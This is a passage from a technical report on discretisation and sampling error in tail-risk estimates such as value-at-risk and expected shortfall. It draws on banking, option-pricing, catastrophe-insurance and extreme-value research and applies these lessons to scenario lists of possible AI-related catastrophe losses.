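| 1996 | −11.1, +1.1 | −7.3, −4.7 | −4.6, −1.2 | −12.7, −9.3 |
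| 1997 | −9.3, +10.5 | −11.1, −7.6 | −3.4, −1.0 | −16.8, −12.8 |
| 1998 | −2.9, +15.7 | −6.7, −4.9 | −7.1, −4.0 | −14.4, −10.8 |

The coarse set underestimated VaR in all 20 cases, and the fine set in 15. Using six times as many scenarios reduced the average absolute error only from 9.6% to 6.6%.

In three cases, all caps and floors, the finer set was further from the benchmark. The worst was in 1998, when the error went from −2.9% with the coarse set to +15.7% with the fine set. At the 95% level in the same year, the coarse set was within 1% of the benchmark and the fine set was 24% too high. A bank that moved from 315 scenarios to 1,925 would have had good reason to trust the second estimate more, even though it was less accurate.

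Repeating the calculation would not have revealed the error. For caps and floors in 1995, the 20 runs with the coarse set had an average VaR of $55.37 (the amounts are small because Abken's portfolios were tiny) and a standard deviation of only $0.81, or about 1.5%. The benchmark was $70.88. Its runs varied more than three times as much in percentage terms because each had a tenth as many draws, so the coarse set looked more precise despite its error. The 20 runs agreed because they all sampled the same 315 stored values per currency, and more runs would only have produced a more stable estimate of the same wrong value.

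Two sets of scenarios are not enough to show a pattern, so Abken then tested 30 sets on a simpler problem, a portfolio of two correlated assets. He divided each asset's price into 5 states, then 7, 9, and so on up to 63. He drew a million samples for each set, which made sampling error very small, and repeated the exercise with a portfolio of options on the two assets.

With few states, the VaR could swing by 15 to 20 percentage points from one version to the next. The swings shrank as the number of states grew, but were still sizeable near the largest number tested. Rerunning everything with new random numbers produced almost the same graph, so the swings came from the states, not chance.

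The errors were concentrated in the tail. For the two-asset portfolio, the VaR varied about 100 times as much across the 30 versions as the median result did, and about 25 times as much as the average. The 99% VaR also tended to be too low by a larger margin than the 95% VaR. For the options portfolio, a large underestimate faded only at around 13 to 20 states per factor, which Abken thought was probably too many for a real bank. Using 20 states for each of four factors would produce 160,000 scenarios per currency.

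Abken pointed out that a coarse set can be accurate, but users cannot tell which number of states will give an accurate result. He therefore advised banks using the method to check their VaR periodically against ordinary Monte Carlo simulation or another method. He noted that his percentages applied to his particular portfolios, though others he tried behaved similarly.

### Why the error changes direction

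A single normally distributed loss is enough to reproduce the pattern. Suppose a loss has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Its true 99% VaR is 2.33 and its true expected shortfall over the worst 1% is 2.67. The table shows what happens when binomial states replace the continuous loss:

| Number of states | 99% VaR | Error | Expected shortfall | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | −14% | 2.00 | −25% |
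| 7 | 2.45 | +5% | 2.45 | −8% |
| 9 | 2.12 | −9% | 2.40 | −10% |
| 11 | 2.53 | +9% | 2.59 | −3% |
| 13 | 2.31 | −1% | 2.51 | −6% |
| 15 | 2.14 | −8% | 2.54 | −5% |

There are no random draws in this calculation, so all of the error is discretisation error.

With seven states, the outermost state is at 2.45 and has a probability of 1/64, or 1.56%. That is more than 1%, so the VaR is 2.45. With nine states, the outermost state moves out to 2.83, but its probability drops to 0.39%, so the VaR falls to the next state in, at 2.12. With 11 states, that second state moves out to 2.53, and the two outermost states together have a probability of 1.07%, just enough to keep the VaR there. With 13 states, the VaR falls again, to the third state from the outside.

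So as the analyst adds states, the VaR moves outwards with one of them until too little probability is left at or beyond it, then drops back to the next state inwards. Gibson and Pritsker (2000), in *Improving Grid-based Methods for Estimating Value at Risk of Fixed-Income Portfolios*, gave the same explanation for Abken's swings. Thirteen states give nearly the right answer here only because one of them happens to lie close to 2.33. With 15 states the estimate is 8% too low, and an analyst could not tell from either result how accurate it was.

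The swings shrink as fast as the gap between states, which is 2 ÷ √m standard deviations, where m is the number of coin tosses. With 15 states, the gap is 23% of the true VaR. With 63, the most that Abken tried, it is 11%. Halving the gap takes four times as many coin tosses, so an analyst who starts with 5 states needs 17 to halve it once and 65 to halve it twice. With three factors, those two steps raise the number of scenarios from 125 to 4,913 and then to 274,625.

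The binomial states have an average of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of exactly 1, however many there are, which also explains why the comparison of averages and standard deviations was so reassuring. A portfolio that responds almost in proportion to the risk factors will pass that comparison even with very few states, although its VaR may be off by 14%. Matching further properties would help, but it wouldn't guarantee an accurate VaR. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026) starts from a fixed list of possible losses and considers every set of probabilities that gives the right average loss, the right average squared loss and so on. Many different sets can meet these conditions, and their VaRs can differ.

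In this example, the estimate of expected shortfall is always too low, because each state in the tail represents a range of losses and there is nothing beyond the last state. After the first step, though, its errors change less from row to row than those of VaR. A mathematical result is consistent with this difference. *Convergence rates for truncated and discretised signature expansions* (2026), which studies a way of approximating random processes, finds that a bound on the approximation error leads directly to a bound on the error in coherent risk measures, the class that includes expected shortfall. For VaR, it needs an extra assumption about the true distribution, which is a problem for people estimating AI losses because they don't know that distribution.

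### The same problem in option pricing

People who price options had already seen these swings. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed "strike" price on a future date. In a binomial model, the share price goes up or down by a set factor at each of n steps, which leaves n + 1 possible final prices. As n grows, the model's price for a simple option approaches the exact answer from the Black-Scholes formula, but it oscillates around that answer on the way.

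Leisen and Reimer, in *Binomial Models for Option Valuation*, traced the oscillation to the position of the strike price. The model puts all its probability on the final prices and none between them. Each change in the number of steps moves those prices but not the strike, so probability keeps jumping from one side of the strike to the other. They also noticed that the estimates repeatedly match the true value by accident.

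Viitasaari (2012), in *Rate of convergence for discrete approximation of option prices*, points out that doubling the number of steps can increase the error. In the standard model, he adds, prices converge faster for call options than for digital options, which pay a fixed sum if the share finishes above a threshold and nothing otherwise. With n steps, the error for a call shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the general guarantee, which also covers options whose payoff jumps suddenly, is only 1/√n. At those rates, reducing the error to a tenth takes ten times as many steps for the call and 100 times as many for the digital option.

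Apart from discounting, the value of a digital option that pays $1 is the probability that the price ends above the threshold. VaR is the threshold at which this exceedance probability falls to 1%, so, like the digital option, it converges more slowly and less smoothly than a call does. Expected shortfall is closer to a call because it depends on how far losses go beyond a threshold as well as how often they exceed it.

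*Quantum Risk Analysis of Financial Derivatives* (2024) explains that the error in the VaR is roughly the error in the probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the shape of the distribution at the VaR. The factor is large where the probability density is low. Suppose a scenario set puts the chance of exceeding some loss at 1.1% when it is really 1%. For the normally distributed loss above, correcting this would change the 99% VaR by about 1.5%. For a loss with a tail index of 1, like that reported for non-life insurance, the change would be about 9%, roughly six times as large.

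Researchers have largely fixed the problem for options. Leisen and Reimer redesigned the model so that its prices approach the exact answer smoothly and much faster. Smooth convergence also lets an analyst extrapolate to the price the model is approaching. But these designs work by lining up the possible prices with the strike, and they don't necessarily help with a different option.

An analyst can use this idea when the threshold is known in advance. For SB 53's $1 billion threshold, the analyst can split scenario 1's range of losses at $1 billion and give each part its own probability. If half of scenario 1's probability lies above the threshold, the annual chance of exceeding it is 13.89%, instead of the 8.89% or 18.89% that a single point gives. This approach does not work for VaR, because VaR is itself the threshold being estimated.

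### Better grids

In their reply to Jamshidian and Zhu, Gibson and Pritsker showed that the same scenarios can work well for one portfolio and badly for another. In one example, a portfolio had equal amounts at stake in each of three factors, which had 7, 5 and 3 states. The true 99% VaR was $46.64, and scenario simulation gave $49, which is 5% too high. They then moved nearly all of the risk to the third factor while keeping the true VaR the same, and the estimate fell to $31.20, which is 33% too low. The worst of the third factor's three states had a probability of 25%, so no state represented a loss that happens 1% of the time.

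Jamshidian and Zhu had argued that their method covered rare events because some of the 105 scenarios had a probability of only 0.024%. But those scenarios are rare combinations of moderate states, and they don't include extreme values of the one factor that matters.

Gibson and Pritsker found a second problem in the choice of factors. Jamshidian and Zhu kept the factors that best explained changes in interest rates, which may not be the ones that best explain the portfolio's losses. In one example, a bank holds a one-year bond and has bet against a ten-year bond, so it loses money when the one-year rate rises and the ten-year rate falls. In a one-factor model the two rates always move together, and the model gave a VaR of at most 2 when the true 99% VaR was 7.3. Adding more states couldn't correct this, because the scenarios that cause the losses aren't in the model. Gibson and Pritsker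 suggested choosing factors by how well they explain changes in the portfolio's value.

Grid Monte Carlo keeps the portfolio values stored for each state but stops rounding the draws to those states. It draws from the continuous distribution and interpolates the portfolio's value between the stored points. For a bond portfolio with a true 99% VaR of 2,884, scenario simulation gave 1,827. Grid Monte Carlo gave 2,879 using a straight line between the stored points and 2,887 using a curve fitted around the nearest point.

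Interpolation also introduces errors. For a portfolio of options with a true VaR of 92, scenario simulation gave 95, interpolating with a curve gave 91, and interpolating with a straight line gave 85. Scenario simulation, the crudest of the three methods, was more accurate than the straight line because the value of the options bent sharply between the stored points.

Later work has focused on where to put the points. One approach, Chebyshev interpolation, fits a polynomial through points that are closer together near the ends of a range. *Chebyshev Methods for Ultra-efficient Risk Calculations* (2018) claims that it outperforms straight lines and standard curves by orders of magnitude. Wilkens (2021) found in an exploratory study that it generally did better than evenly spaced grids for VaR and expected shortfall, but that its errors were difficult to control. *Function approximations for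 counterparty credit exposure calculations* (2025) applies it to the losses a bank could suffer if a trading partner defaulted. The method relies on the value changing smoothly, so it suits many financial contracts better than a disaster in which a power grid either holds or fails.

*Informative Risk Measures in the Banking Industry* (2025) describes another approach, which chooses points to represent the whole distribution by minimising the average squared distance between each possible loss and its nearest point. This rule is poor for tail estimates because most losses are near the middle, so it puts most of the points there. With five points for a standard normal distribution, the outermost is at 1.72, which makes the 99% VaR 26% too low, compared with 14% for the binomial states.

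*Problem-driven scenario generation* (Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace, 2015) concentrates scenarios in the tail. VaR and expected shortfall depend only on the tail, so merging all other outcomes into a single scenario changes neither figure. The paper's algorithm draws random outcomes until it has enough in the tail and merges the rest. In tests on investment portfolios, this led to better and more stable choices than ordinary sampling.

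For the normal loss above, suppose the analyst again has five states, but uses one for everything below 2 standard deviations and divides the rest into four equally likely slices, each represented by its median. The estimated 99% VaR is then 2.39, an error of less than 3% instead of 14%.

In the worked example, an analyst could merge scenarios 1, 2 and 3 into one with a loss of a few billion dollars without changing the 99% VaR or the expected shortfall. The time saved would be better spent dividing scenarios 4 to 7 into more detailed versions. But the analyst has to know which outcomes belong in the tail. *Scenario generation for single-period portfolio selection problems with tail risk measures* (Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace, 2015) proved that if part of the tail is merged by mistake, under mild conditions VaR and expected shortfall can come out too low but not too high.

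### What carries over to AI

Banks now have much faster computers, which Abken expected might eventually make such shortcuts unnecessary. AI analysts are still where banks were when each valuation took a long time to compute, except that their scenarios need experts' time instead of processor time. They are therefore likely to keep using short lists and to face the same kind of discretisation error.

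Scenario 4 in the worked example shows how this can happen. It has a 1% annual probability and a loss of $20 billion. Suppose that the loss could really be anything from $10 billion to $30 billion, with every amount equally likely, while the other six scenarios stay as they are. The 99% VaR for the whole table is then $27.8 billion. An analyst could approach this figure by dividing the range into equal parts and using the midpoint of each:

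| Parts | 99% VaR ($ billion) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | −28% |
| 2 | 25.0 | −10% |
| 3 | 26.7 | −4% |
| 5 | 28.0 | +1% |
| 9 | 28.9 | +4% |
| 10 | 27.0 | −3% |

Going from one part to three removes most of the error. Going from five to nine makes the estimate worse, and adding a tenth turns an overestimate into an underestimate. The simplest way to avoid this is to draw the loss from the continuous range in the simulation, as Gibson and Pritsker did.

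All of these figures approach $27.8 billion only because the range and its shape were fixed at the start. If the range were $10 billion to $50 billion, the answer would be $45.6 billion, and finer divisions would approach it just as reliably. The choice of range matters far more than the choice between three parts and ten, and dividing the range more finely doesn't show whether it is right.

The main difference between Abken's problem and an AI analyst's is that Abken had a distribution to approximate. Fairbrother and colleagues note that a scenario set can either approximate a continuous distribution or be the model itself. Abken's sets approximated a distribution for interest and exchange rates, estimated from market data, and the proof guaranteed that with enough states their VaR would converge to the distribution's VaR. The distribution may not have matched the markets, but it gave him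 a definite answer to compare with.

When Abken went from 315 scenarios to 1,925, he divided the same total probability into smaller pieces. A list of AI scenarios has no underlying distribution to divide this way, so a team that adds an eighth scenario usually adds a new event with its own probability, which changes the quantity being estimated. If the new event costs $5 trillion and has a probability of 0.0002, expected shortfall rises from $177 billion to about $277 billion. The next scenario could have a similar effect, and no theorem guarantees that the changes will get smaller. If they do, the team may have covered most of the risk, or it may just be unable to think of more scenarios.

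Abken had a benchmark, so he could say that an estimate was 22% too low. Without one, an AI team can still test for discretisation error by dividing the same losses into a different number of parts and recalculating the VaR. If the figure moves by 10%, the team should report a range at least that wide. If it hardly moves, the team has ruled out one source of error, but it still needs a cross-check on whether the losses and probabilities themselves are reasonable.

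## Deciding how many scenarios and simulated years are enough

A team can try to improve a tail estimate by adding scenarios or simulating more years, but people often confuse the two. Adding scenarios increases what can happen in the model, while simulating more years only makes the results match the existing model more closely. Drawing a million years from the seven-scenario table leaves the same seven possible losses, with the same probabilities.

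### What more simulated years can do

Arithmetic gives the exact expected shortfall for the seven-scenario table, $177 billion, so the table can be used to test how much error a simulation adds. In 10,000 simulated years, scenario 7 would happen nine times on average, but it could easily happen six or twelve times by chance. The estimated expected shortfall therefore has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about $31 billion, or 18%. In about one run in nine, losses above $20 billion would also occur by chance in more than 100 of the 10,000 years, which would put the 99% VaR at $50 billion instead of $20 billion.

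With a million simulated years, the standard error falls to about $3 billion, and almost every run gives the right VaR. But those simulated years provide no evidence about whether scenario 7 has a probability of 0.0009, or whether an eighth scenario belongs on the list.

Moody's (2024), which sells catastrophe models to insurers, describes a model as converged when the distribution of simulated losses stops changing significantly with more simulations. This is a sensible test of whether enough simulations have been run, but it can't be used to check for missing scenarios, because a table that left out scenario 7 could also pass.

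Simulation is useful when scenarios have ranges of losses or can happen in the same year, because there are too many combinations to add up by hand. The analyst then needs to know how many years to simulate.

### The sampling error of a simulated VaR

Zhang (2022), in *Required Sample Size in Capital Modeling*, reviews the standard formula for the random error in a simulated VaR. With t for the tail probability, N for the number of simulated years and f for the probability density at the VaR, it is:

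standard error = √(t × (1 − t) ÷ N) ÷ f

The density is low where simulated losses are far apart, so the error is larger there. In a power-law tail, the chance of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to 1 ÷ xᵃ, where a is the tail index. The density at the VaR is then a × t ÷ VaR, and the error as a share of the VaR becomes:

relative standard error ≈ (1 ÷ a) × √((1 − t) ÷ (N × t))

For a tail index of 1 and a 99.9% VaR, t is 0.001, and 10,000 simulated years give an error of about 32%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 400,000 years. The table shows how much this depends on the tail index and on how far into the tail the analyst looks:

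| Tail index | Error in 99% VaR, 10,000 years | Error in 99.9% VaR, 10,000 years | Years for a 5% error, 99% VaR | Years for a 5% error, 99.9% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 16% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 10% | 32% | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 63% | 160,000 | 1,600,000 |

The errors are large because N × t, the number of simulated years beyond the VaR, is small. Only about ten of 10,000 years lie beyond the 99.9% VaR. With so few, the error is also asymmetric. For a tail index of 1, about 90% of estimates would fall between 36% too low and 84% too high. The analyst also has to estimate the tail index, which is hard from a handful of large losses.

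Zhang applied the formulas to a hypothetical insurer with $1 billion in property premiums and average catastrophe losses of about $160 million a year. To be 95% sure that its estimate is within $100 million of the true figure, the insurer needs about 150,000 simulated years for the 1-in-1,000-year loss and 310,000 for the 1-in-2,000-year loss. It needs about 457,000 for expected shortfall over the worst 0.1%. Estimating the average loss to within $2 million takes only 9,100 years. The formula for expected shortfall again works only if the tail index is above 2.

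An analyst can also estimate the error from a single run. Marcus (2023), in *Simulation Uncertainty*, a presentation from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, uses the gaps between the simulated losses on either side of the VaR:

relative standard error ≈ √(N × t × (1 − t)) ÷ O × (highest − lowest) ÷ VaR

Here O is the number of losses in the chosen neighbourhood, and the highest and lowest are the losses at its two ends. Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals Combining Loss Metrics* gives figures from 10,000 simulated years of US hurricane losses for a made-up company. The 1-in-250-year loss is the 40th largest, at $153.6 million. The loss four places higher is $161.9 million, and the loss four places lower is $141.2 million. With O = 8, the formula gives an error of about 11%.

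Marcus showed that this error estimate itself has a relative error of roughly 1 ÷ √O, where O is the number of losses used. For eight losses that is about 35%, so the 11% could easily be 7% or 15%. He recommends using more than 100 losses. A 10,000-year run has only 39 losses above the 40th largest, so it can't provide 50 on each side of it.

In Marcus's case studies, estimates were least stable for reinsurance that pays only after a very large catastrophe. He advises simulating more than two million years if a decision depends on such estimates and the business is concentrated in one region or type of disaster. He doubts that even several million years would stabilize all the tail estimates.

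### Importance sampling

Analysts can achieve the same sampling error with far fewer draws if they draw from the tail more often. In importance sampling, the computer draws from altered probabilities that favour large losses. It then weights each draw by its original probability divided by its altered one, so the estimate is still correct on average.

If an analyst makes 1,000 ordinary draws from the seven-scenario table, there is a 41% chance that scenario 7 never appears. If the analyst raises its sampling probability from 0.0009 to 0.2, it should appear about 200 times, and each appearance counts as 0.0009 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0045 of a draw. The relative standard error of scenario 7's estimated contribution to the expected loss then drops from 105% to about 6%. Ordinary sampling would need about 278,000 draws to be as precise.

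The altered probabilities have to make important losses more likely to be drawn. If they make one rarer than it really is, most runs will miss it and produce similar estimates, while the occasional run that includes it will give that draw an enormous weight. The analyst should therefore check how much of the estimate comes from the few draws with the largest weights. Importance sampling also assumes that the original probabilities are correct, so an expert's mistake about the probability of scenario 7 would remain in the estimate, however precise it became.

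### How catastrophe modellers set limits

Catastrophe modellers usually work from a catalogue, a long list of simulated years with the events in each. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, from an open-source modelling project, gives 10,000 years as a common length. Some modellers shorten a longer catalogue. AIR Worldwide, for example, described selecting 10,000 years out of 100,000 so that losses in the short catalogue stay as close as possible to those in the long one.

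Marcus points out that his firm runs each of AIR's 10,000 years exactly once, so the catastrophes add no simulation error relative to the catalogue. Repeating the calculation therefore gives the same answer. But the catalogue is still a finite selection from what the model could produce, and a 1-in-1,000-year loss depends on only ten of its years, so getting the same answer again is little evidence that the estimate of that loss is accurate.

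Insurers in Florida must justify their hurricane rates using methods that the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology has accepted. The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) requires modellers to simulate enough years, or sample efficiently enough, to keep the standard error below 2.5% of the estimated average annual loss at county level. They must also explain how they chose the sample size, report their convergence tests and state how many hurricanes or trials they used.

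The number of years this takes depends on how variable the losses are:

years needed = (standard deviation ÷ average loss ÷ 0.025)²

Simulating 10,000 years is enough to meet Florida's standard if the standard deviation is 2.5 times the average loss. In the seven-scenario table, the standard deviation is 13.4 times the average, so a simulation would need about 287,000 years.

That standard covers only the average loss. For rare losses, with annual probabilities down to 0.1%, the commission asks modellers to report 10% and 90% levels alongside the estimate, but it doesn't limit the gap between them. On another form, it asks for losses as rare as 1 in 10,000 years and allows modellers to explain why their method can't produce a viable answer. AI analysts would do well to report such ranges too, and especially to explain when their methods can't produce a viable answer.

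Demanding a 2.5% sampling error for the tail would make little sense, because other errors are much larger. Guy Carpenter (2011) put the uncertainty in losses expected once every 100 years or less often at multiples of the estimate. It attributed part of this to "sampling error", by which it meant error from the short historical record, and simulating more years does not reduce that error.

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If uncertain inputs contribute an error of 50% and sampling in the simulation contributes 10%, the total is √(50² + 10²) = 51%. Eliminating the sampling error would reduce the total by only one percentage point. An AI team can reasonably stop adding simulated years once the sampling error is about a fifth of the input error.

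### Where to put extra scenarios

Where another scenario is most useful depends on the tail measure. To estimate VaR, the analyst needs detail about losses near the VaR level, such as whether part of scenario 4 costs more than $20 billion.

Zhu, Liu and Kuang (2025), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Value-at-Risk via Nested Simulation*, use this property to save computing time. They generate many market scenarios and quickly estimate the loss in each. They then compare the scenarios in pairs and discard those whose losses are clearly too small or too large to be near the VaR. They use most of the rest of their computing time on the scenarios that remain, with more for those whose losses vary most. The lowest and highest loss estimates among these scenarios, widened for sampling error, give a range for the VaR.

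An AI team could allocate its experts' time in the same way, first asking for rough losses for 50 scenarios and then holding a full workshop on the few near the VaR. The same statistical guarantee would not apply, though, because Zhu and colleagues assume that the scenarios are random draws from a known distribution.

Splitting scenarios 6 and 7, which supply most of the expected shortfall, into more detailed scenarios does not change it if the parts stay in the tail and the average loss stays the same. For example, splitting scenario 7 into two equally likely losses of $500 billion and $1,500 billion leaves expected shortfall at exactly $177 billion.

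Splitting helps when it leads experts to reconsider the average. Suppose they chose $1 trillion because it seemed the most typical loss. When the analyst asks about milder and worse versions, they give a 50% chance of $500 billion, a 30% chance of $1 trillion and a 20% chance of $4 trillion. The average rises to $1.35 trillion and expected shortfall to $209 billion.

Fairbrother and colleagues tested their tail-focused method on portfolios of five and ten stocks for which they could calculate the best choice exactly. They used a distribution fitted to the returns of companies in Britain's FTSE 100 index. They generated 100 scenario sets of each size with each method, and the tail-focused sets did better than ordinary sampling at every size.

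Merging harmless scenarios leaves more of the set for severe ones. On average, an analyst needs 5,000 ordinary draws to get 50 from the worst 1%. But the analyst can merge a scenario safely only if it lies outside the tail for every option under consideration. In a stock portfolio problem, adding stocks creates more possible portfolios, so fewer scenarios are harmless for all of them. A government comparing AI safeguards has the same problem, because a scenario that is minor under one safeguard may be among the worst under another.

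### Choosing safeguards with a short list

A small set of scenarios can also mislead people who use it to make decisions. Mausser and Romanko (2014), in *CVaR Proxies for Minimizing Scenario-Based Value-at-Risk*, chose portfolios from 100 stocks using between 1,000 and 20,000 scenarios, then tested them on a million new scenarios. Portfolios chosen to minimise VaR directly could have a very low VaR on the original scenarios and a much higher VaR on the new ones.

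An optimiser that minimises 95% VaR over 100 scenarios can let the five largest losses grow without limit as long as it reduces the sixth largest. In the tests on stocks with nearly normal returns, minimising expected shortfall at a well-chosen confidence level always gave a lower VaR on the new scenarios than minimising VaR directly.

The same temptation arises with the seven-scenario table. Suppose a government can afford to halve the loss from only one scenario. Halving the loss from scenario 4 cuts the 99% VaR from $20 billion to $10 billion, but reduces expected shortfall only from $177 billion to $176 billion. Halving the loss from scenario 7 leaves the VaR unchanged but reduces expected shortfall to $132 billion. A team that uses its list to choose safeguards should ask another team to write a second list and test the choice on that.

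### A stopping test

No fixed number of scenarios is enough for every estimate, but a team can test whether more work of a particular kind would change the answer. It should decide beforehand how much change it will accept, so that it doesn't simply stop when two results happen to agree. The test has five steps:

1. Repeat the simulation with new random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the computer's draws.
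2. Split some scenarios and merge others, including those on either side of the VaR.
3. Remove each scenario in turn.
4. Move all the probabilities within their plausible ranges, together as well as separately.
5. Report the whole spread of results.

For the first step, Zhang suggests running 20 simulations with different seeds, pooling them into one more accurate estimate, and using the seed whose result was closest to that estimate for further calculations. This saves computing time, but the team should still publish the spread across all 20 runs.

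The table below applies the test to the worked example. The third row treats scenario 4 as a range from $10 billion to $30 billion, then separately merges scenarios 4 and 5 into one with their average loss. The last row assumes that every probability could be a third as high or three times as high:

| Change | 99% VaR ($ billion) | Expected shortfall ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None, exact calculation | 20 | 177 |
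| New seeds, 10,000 years per run | 20 or 50 | 130–230 in about 90% of runs |
| Split scenario 4, or merge it with scenario 5 | 28–30 | 168–178 |
| Remove one scenario at a time | 10–20 | 89–177 |
| Move all probabilities together | 10–200 | 69–416 |

Changing the probabilities one at a time would have missed much of this spread. Any single change of that size leaves the VaR between $20 billion and $50 billion, but changing them together can move it as low as $10 billion or as high as $200 billion. The Florida commission similarly requires modellers to vary their inputs simultaneously, because changing one at a time can't show how they interact. The two ends of the last row are extreme cases, in which every expert estimate is wrong in the same direction.

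An estimate that barely changes after one refinement may still be unreliable, because estimates that rise and fall with refinement, as Abken's did, can agree by coincidence. For example, dividing scenario 4's range into three or ten parts gives almost the same VaR, but dividing it into nine gives a higher one. A team should try several divisions and look at the largest change in the estimate.

The tail figures can also stay stable because a refinement adds detail in the wrong place. If an analyst split scenario 1 into 100 types of software failure, each costing about $1 billion, the list would look more thorough but neither tail figure would change. Even a result that passes all five steps may be wrong if an important scenario is missing, because the test only rearranges, reweights or removes scenarios already on the list.

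In the worked example, the team can remove the seed error by using the exact calculation, and splitting or merging scenarios changes expected shortfall by no more than about 5%. Uncertainty about the scenario probabilities leaves a sixfold range in expected shortfall. The team therefore has no reason to simulate more years and should spend its remaining time on the evidence for the probabilities of scenarios 6 and 7.

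## Estimating losses larger than the worst scenario

Few analysts would defend the zero probability that the seven-scenario table gives to any loss above $1 trillion, but it affects the results as much as any other number in the table. Suppose the team adds an eighth scenario, with an annual probability of 0.0005 and a loss of $5,000 billion:

| Measure | Seven scenarios ($ billion) | Eight scenarios ($ billion) |
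|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 99% VaR | 20 | 20 |
| 99.9% VaR | 200 | 1,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 177 | 426 |

The chance of losing more than $20 billion rises only from 0.89% to 0.94%, so the 99% VaR stays the same. But the expected annual loss doubles, and scenario 8 accounts for more than half of it. The average cost of covering losses above the VaR is about two and a half times as high as before.

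Comparing two teams' lists may suggest how many scenarios are missing, but not how large the losses in those scenarios would be. A team could keep adding scenarios with larger losses, but it would have to assign each a probability without having observed how often such losses occur. Another approach, extreme value theory, estimates the chance of losses beyond the largest on record from the pattern of the large losses that did occur.

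### Extending the tail

The most common version of the theory is the peaks-over-threshold method. The analyst chooses a high threshold, ignores every loss below it, and fits a curve to the amounts by which the remaining losses exceed it. As Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, explain, these excesses can settle into only one family of curves as the threshold rises, the generalised Pareto distribution. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know the shape of the whole loss distribution. For a heavy tail, the chance that a loss already above the threshold exceeds it by more than y is:

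1 ÷ (1 + y ÷ (a × β))^a

Here a is the tail index and β sets the scale in dollars. Far above the threshold, this becomes a simple power law, in which a tenfold larger loss is 10^a times less likely. The analyst can then extrapolate from a loss with probability p to one with a smaller probability q:

loss at q = loss at p × (p ÷ q)^(1 ÷ a)

Starting from a 1-in-100-year loss of $20 billion, the formula gives very different answers for different tail indices:

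| Tail index | 1-in-1,000-year loss ($ billion) | 1-in-10,000-year loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93 | 431 |
| 1 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 0.7 | 537 | 14,400 |

Analysts often estimate the index with the Hill estimator. They divide each loss above the threshold by the threshold, take the natural logarithm of each ratio, average the logarithms, and divide 1 by the average. Suppose a record contains five losses above a threshold of $20 billion: $25 billion, $30 billion, $40 billion, $80 billion and $300 billion. The estimated index is 0.92, which puts the 1-in-1,000-year loss at $242 billion. Without the $300 billion event, the index would be 1.48 and the loss $95 billion.

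A threshold that is too low includes ordinary losses that may follow a different pattern, while one that is too high leaves too few losses to work with. Chen and Wang give a rough rule of using the largest 1% to 5% of losses. There are no losses from AI catastrophes to apply this rule to, so an analyst has to use an index from another kind of event.

### Why the average can be infinite

If the tail index is 1 or below, the average loss is infinite. Losses above $20 billion can be divided into bands that double in size: $20 billion to $40 billion, $40 billion to $80 billion, and so on. With an index of exactly 1, each band is half as likely as the one before, but its losses are twice as large, so every band adds the same amount to the average. There is no last band, so the total grows without limit. With an index of 0.7, each band adds about 23% more than the one before. With an index of 1.5,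 each adds about 29% less, and the average is finite.

Chen and Wang acknowledge that real losses are finite, since the amount of money in the world is limited, but they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better. In practice, an index below 1 means that the average of a loss record never stabilizes, because a few very large events dominate it and a longer record will probably contain larger ones. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, point out that total losses then tend to grow faster than time. With an index of 0.7, a period twice as long would typically have about 2.7 times the losses, even if events were no more frequent.

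If the tail is heavy enough, each new policy also adds to an insurer's catastrophe exposure faster than to its premiums. Suppose an insurer takes on ten independent risks of the same kind instead of one and collects ten times the premium. Far into the tail, with an index of 1.5, the loss at a given probability is only about 4.6 times as large, so the insurer gains from spreading its risk. With an index of 0.7, the loss is about 27 times as large. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if companies make little effort to control extreme risks.

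### Measured tail indices

Chen and Wang collected indices that other researchers had measured:

| Type of loss | Tail index |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6–0.7 |
| Cyber incidents | 0.6–0.7 |
| Banks' operational losses, by line of business | 0.7–1.2 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6–1.5 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 |

They also cite indices of 1 or below for cost overruns in IT projects, and below 1 for deaths in pandemics. But they were looking for examples of infinite-mean losses, so their list is not a fair sample of all risks.

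Cyber losses are probably the closest match for AI, and researchers disagree about them. Maillart and Sornette studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data between 2000 and 2008 and estimated a tail index of 0.7, give or take 0.1. In *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) later examined 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each and found that the tail was getting heavier, with the index falling from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015.

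Both papers counted stolen records, not money. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, found that financial losses have a somewhat lighter tail than record counts, and that the tail index for financial losses was below 1 in most cases. Their data included 5,789 financial losses from the data company Advisen and 2,123 from a second database. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, used 3,792 Advisen losses, and their estimates of the index were typically below 0.5. The two results are not fully independent because both use Advisen data. Advisen had recorded more than 130,000 events, but fewer than 3% included both a financial loss and enough information about the company.

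By contrast, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) concluded that the average loss is finite. It estimated a tail index of 1.24 from 60,985 losses reported to the French gendarmerie, and the average is finite when the index is above 1. Its range for the index, 1.21 to 1.26, covered only the variation within its own method. When the paper applied the Hill estimator to the same data, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.73 to 1.82, which includes both finite and infinite averages. For a 1-in-100-year loss of $20 billion, that interval gives a 1-in-1,000-year loss anywhere from $71 billion to $469 billion.

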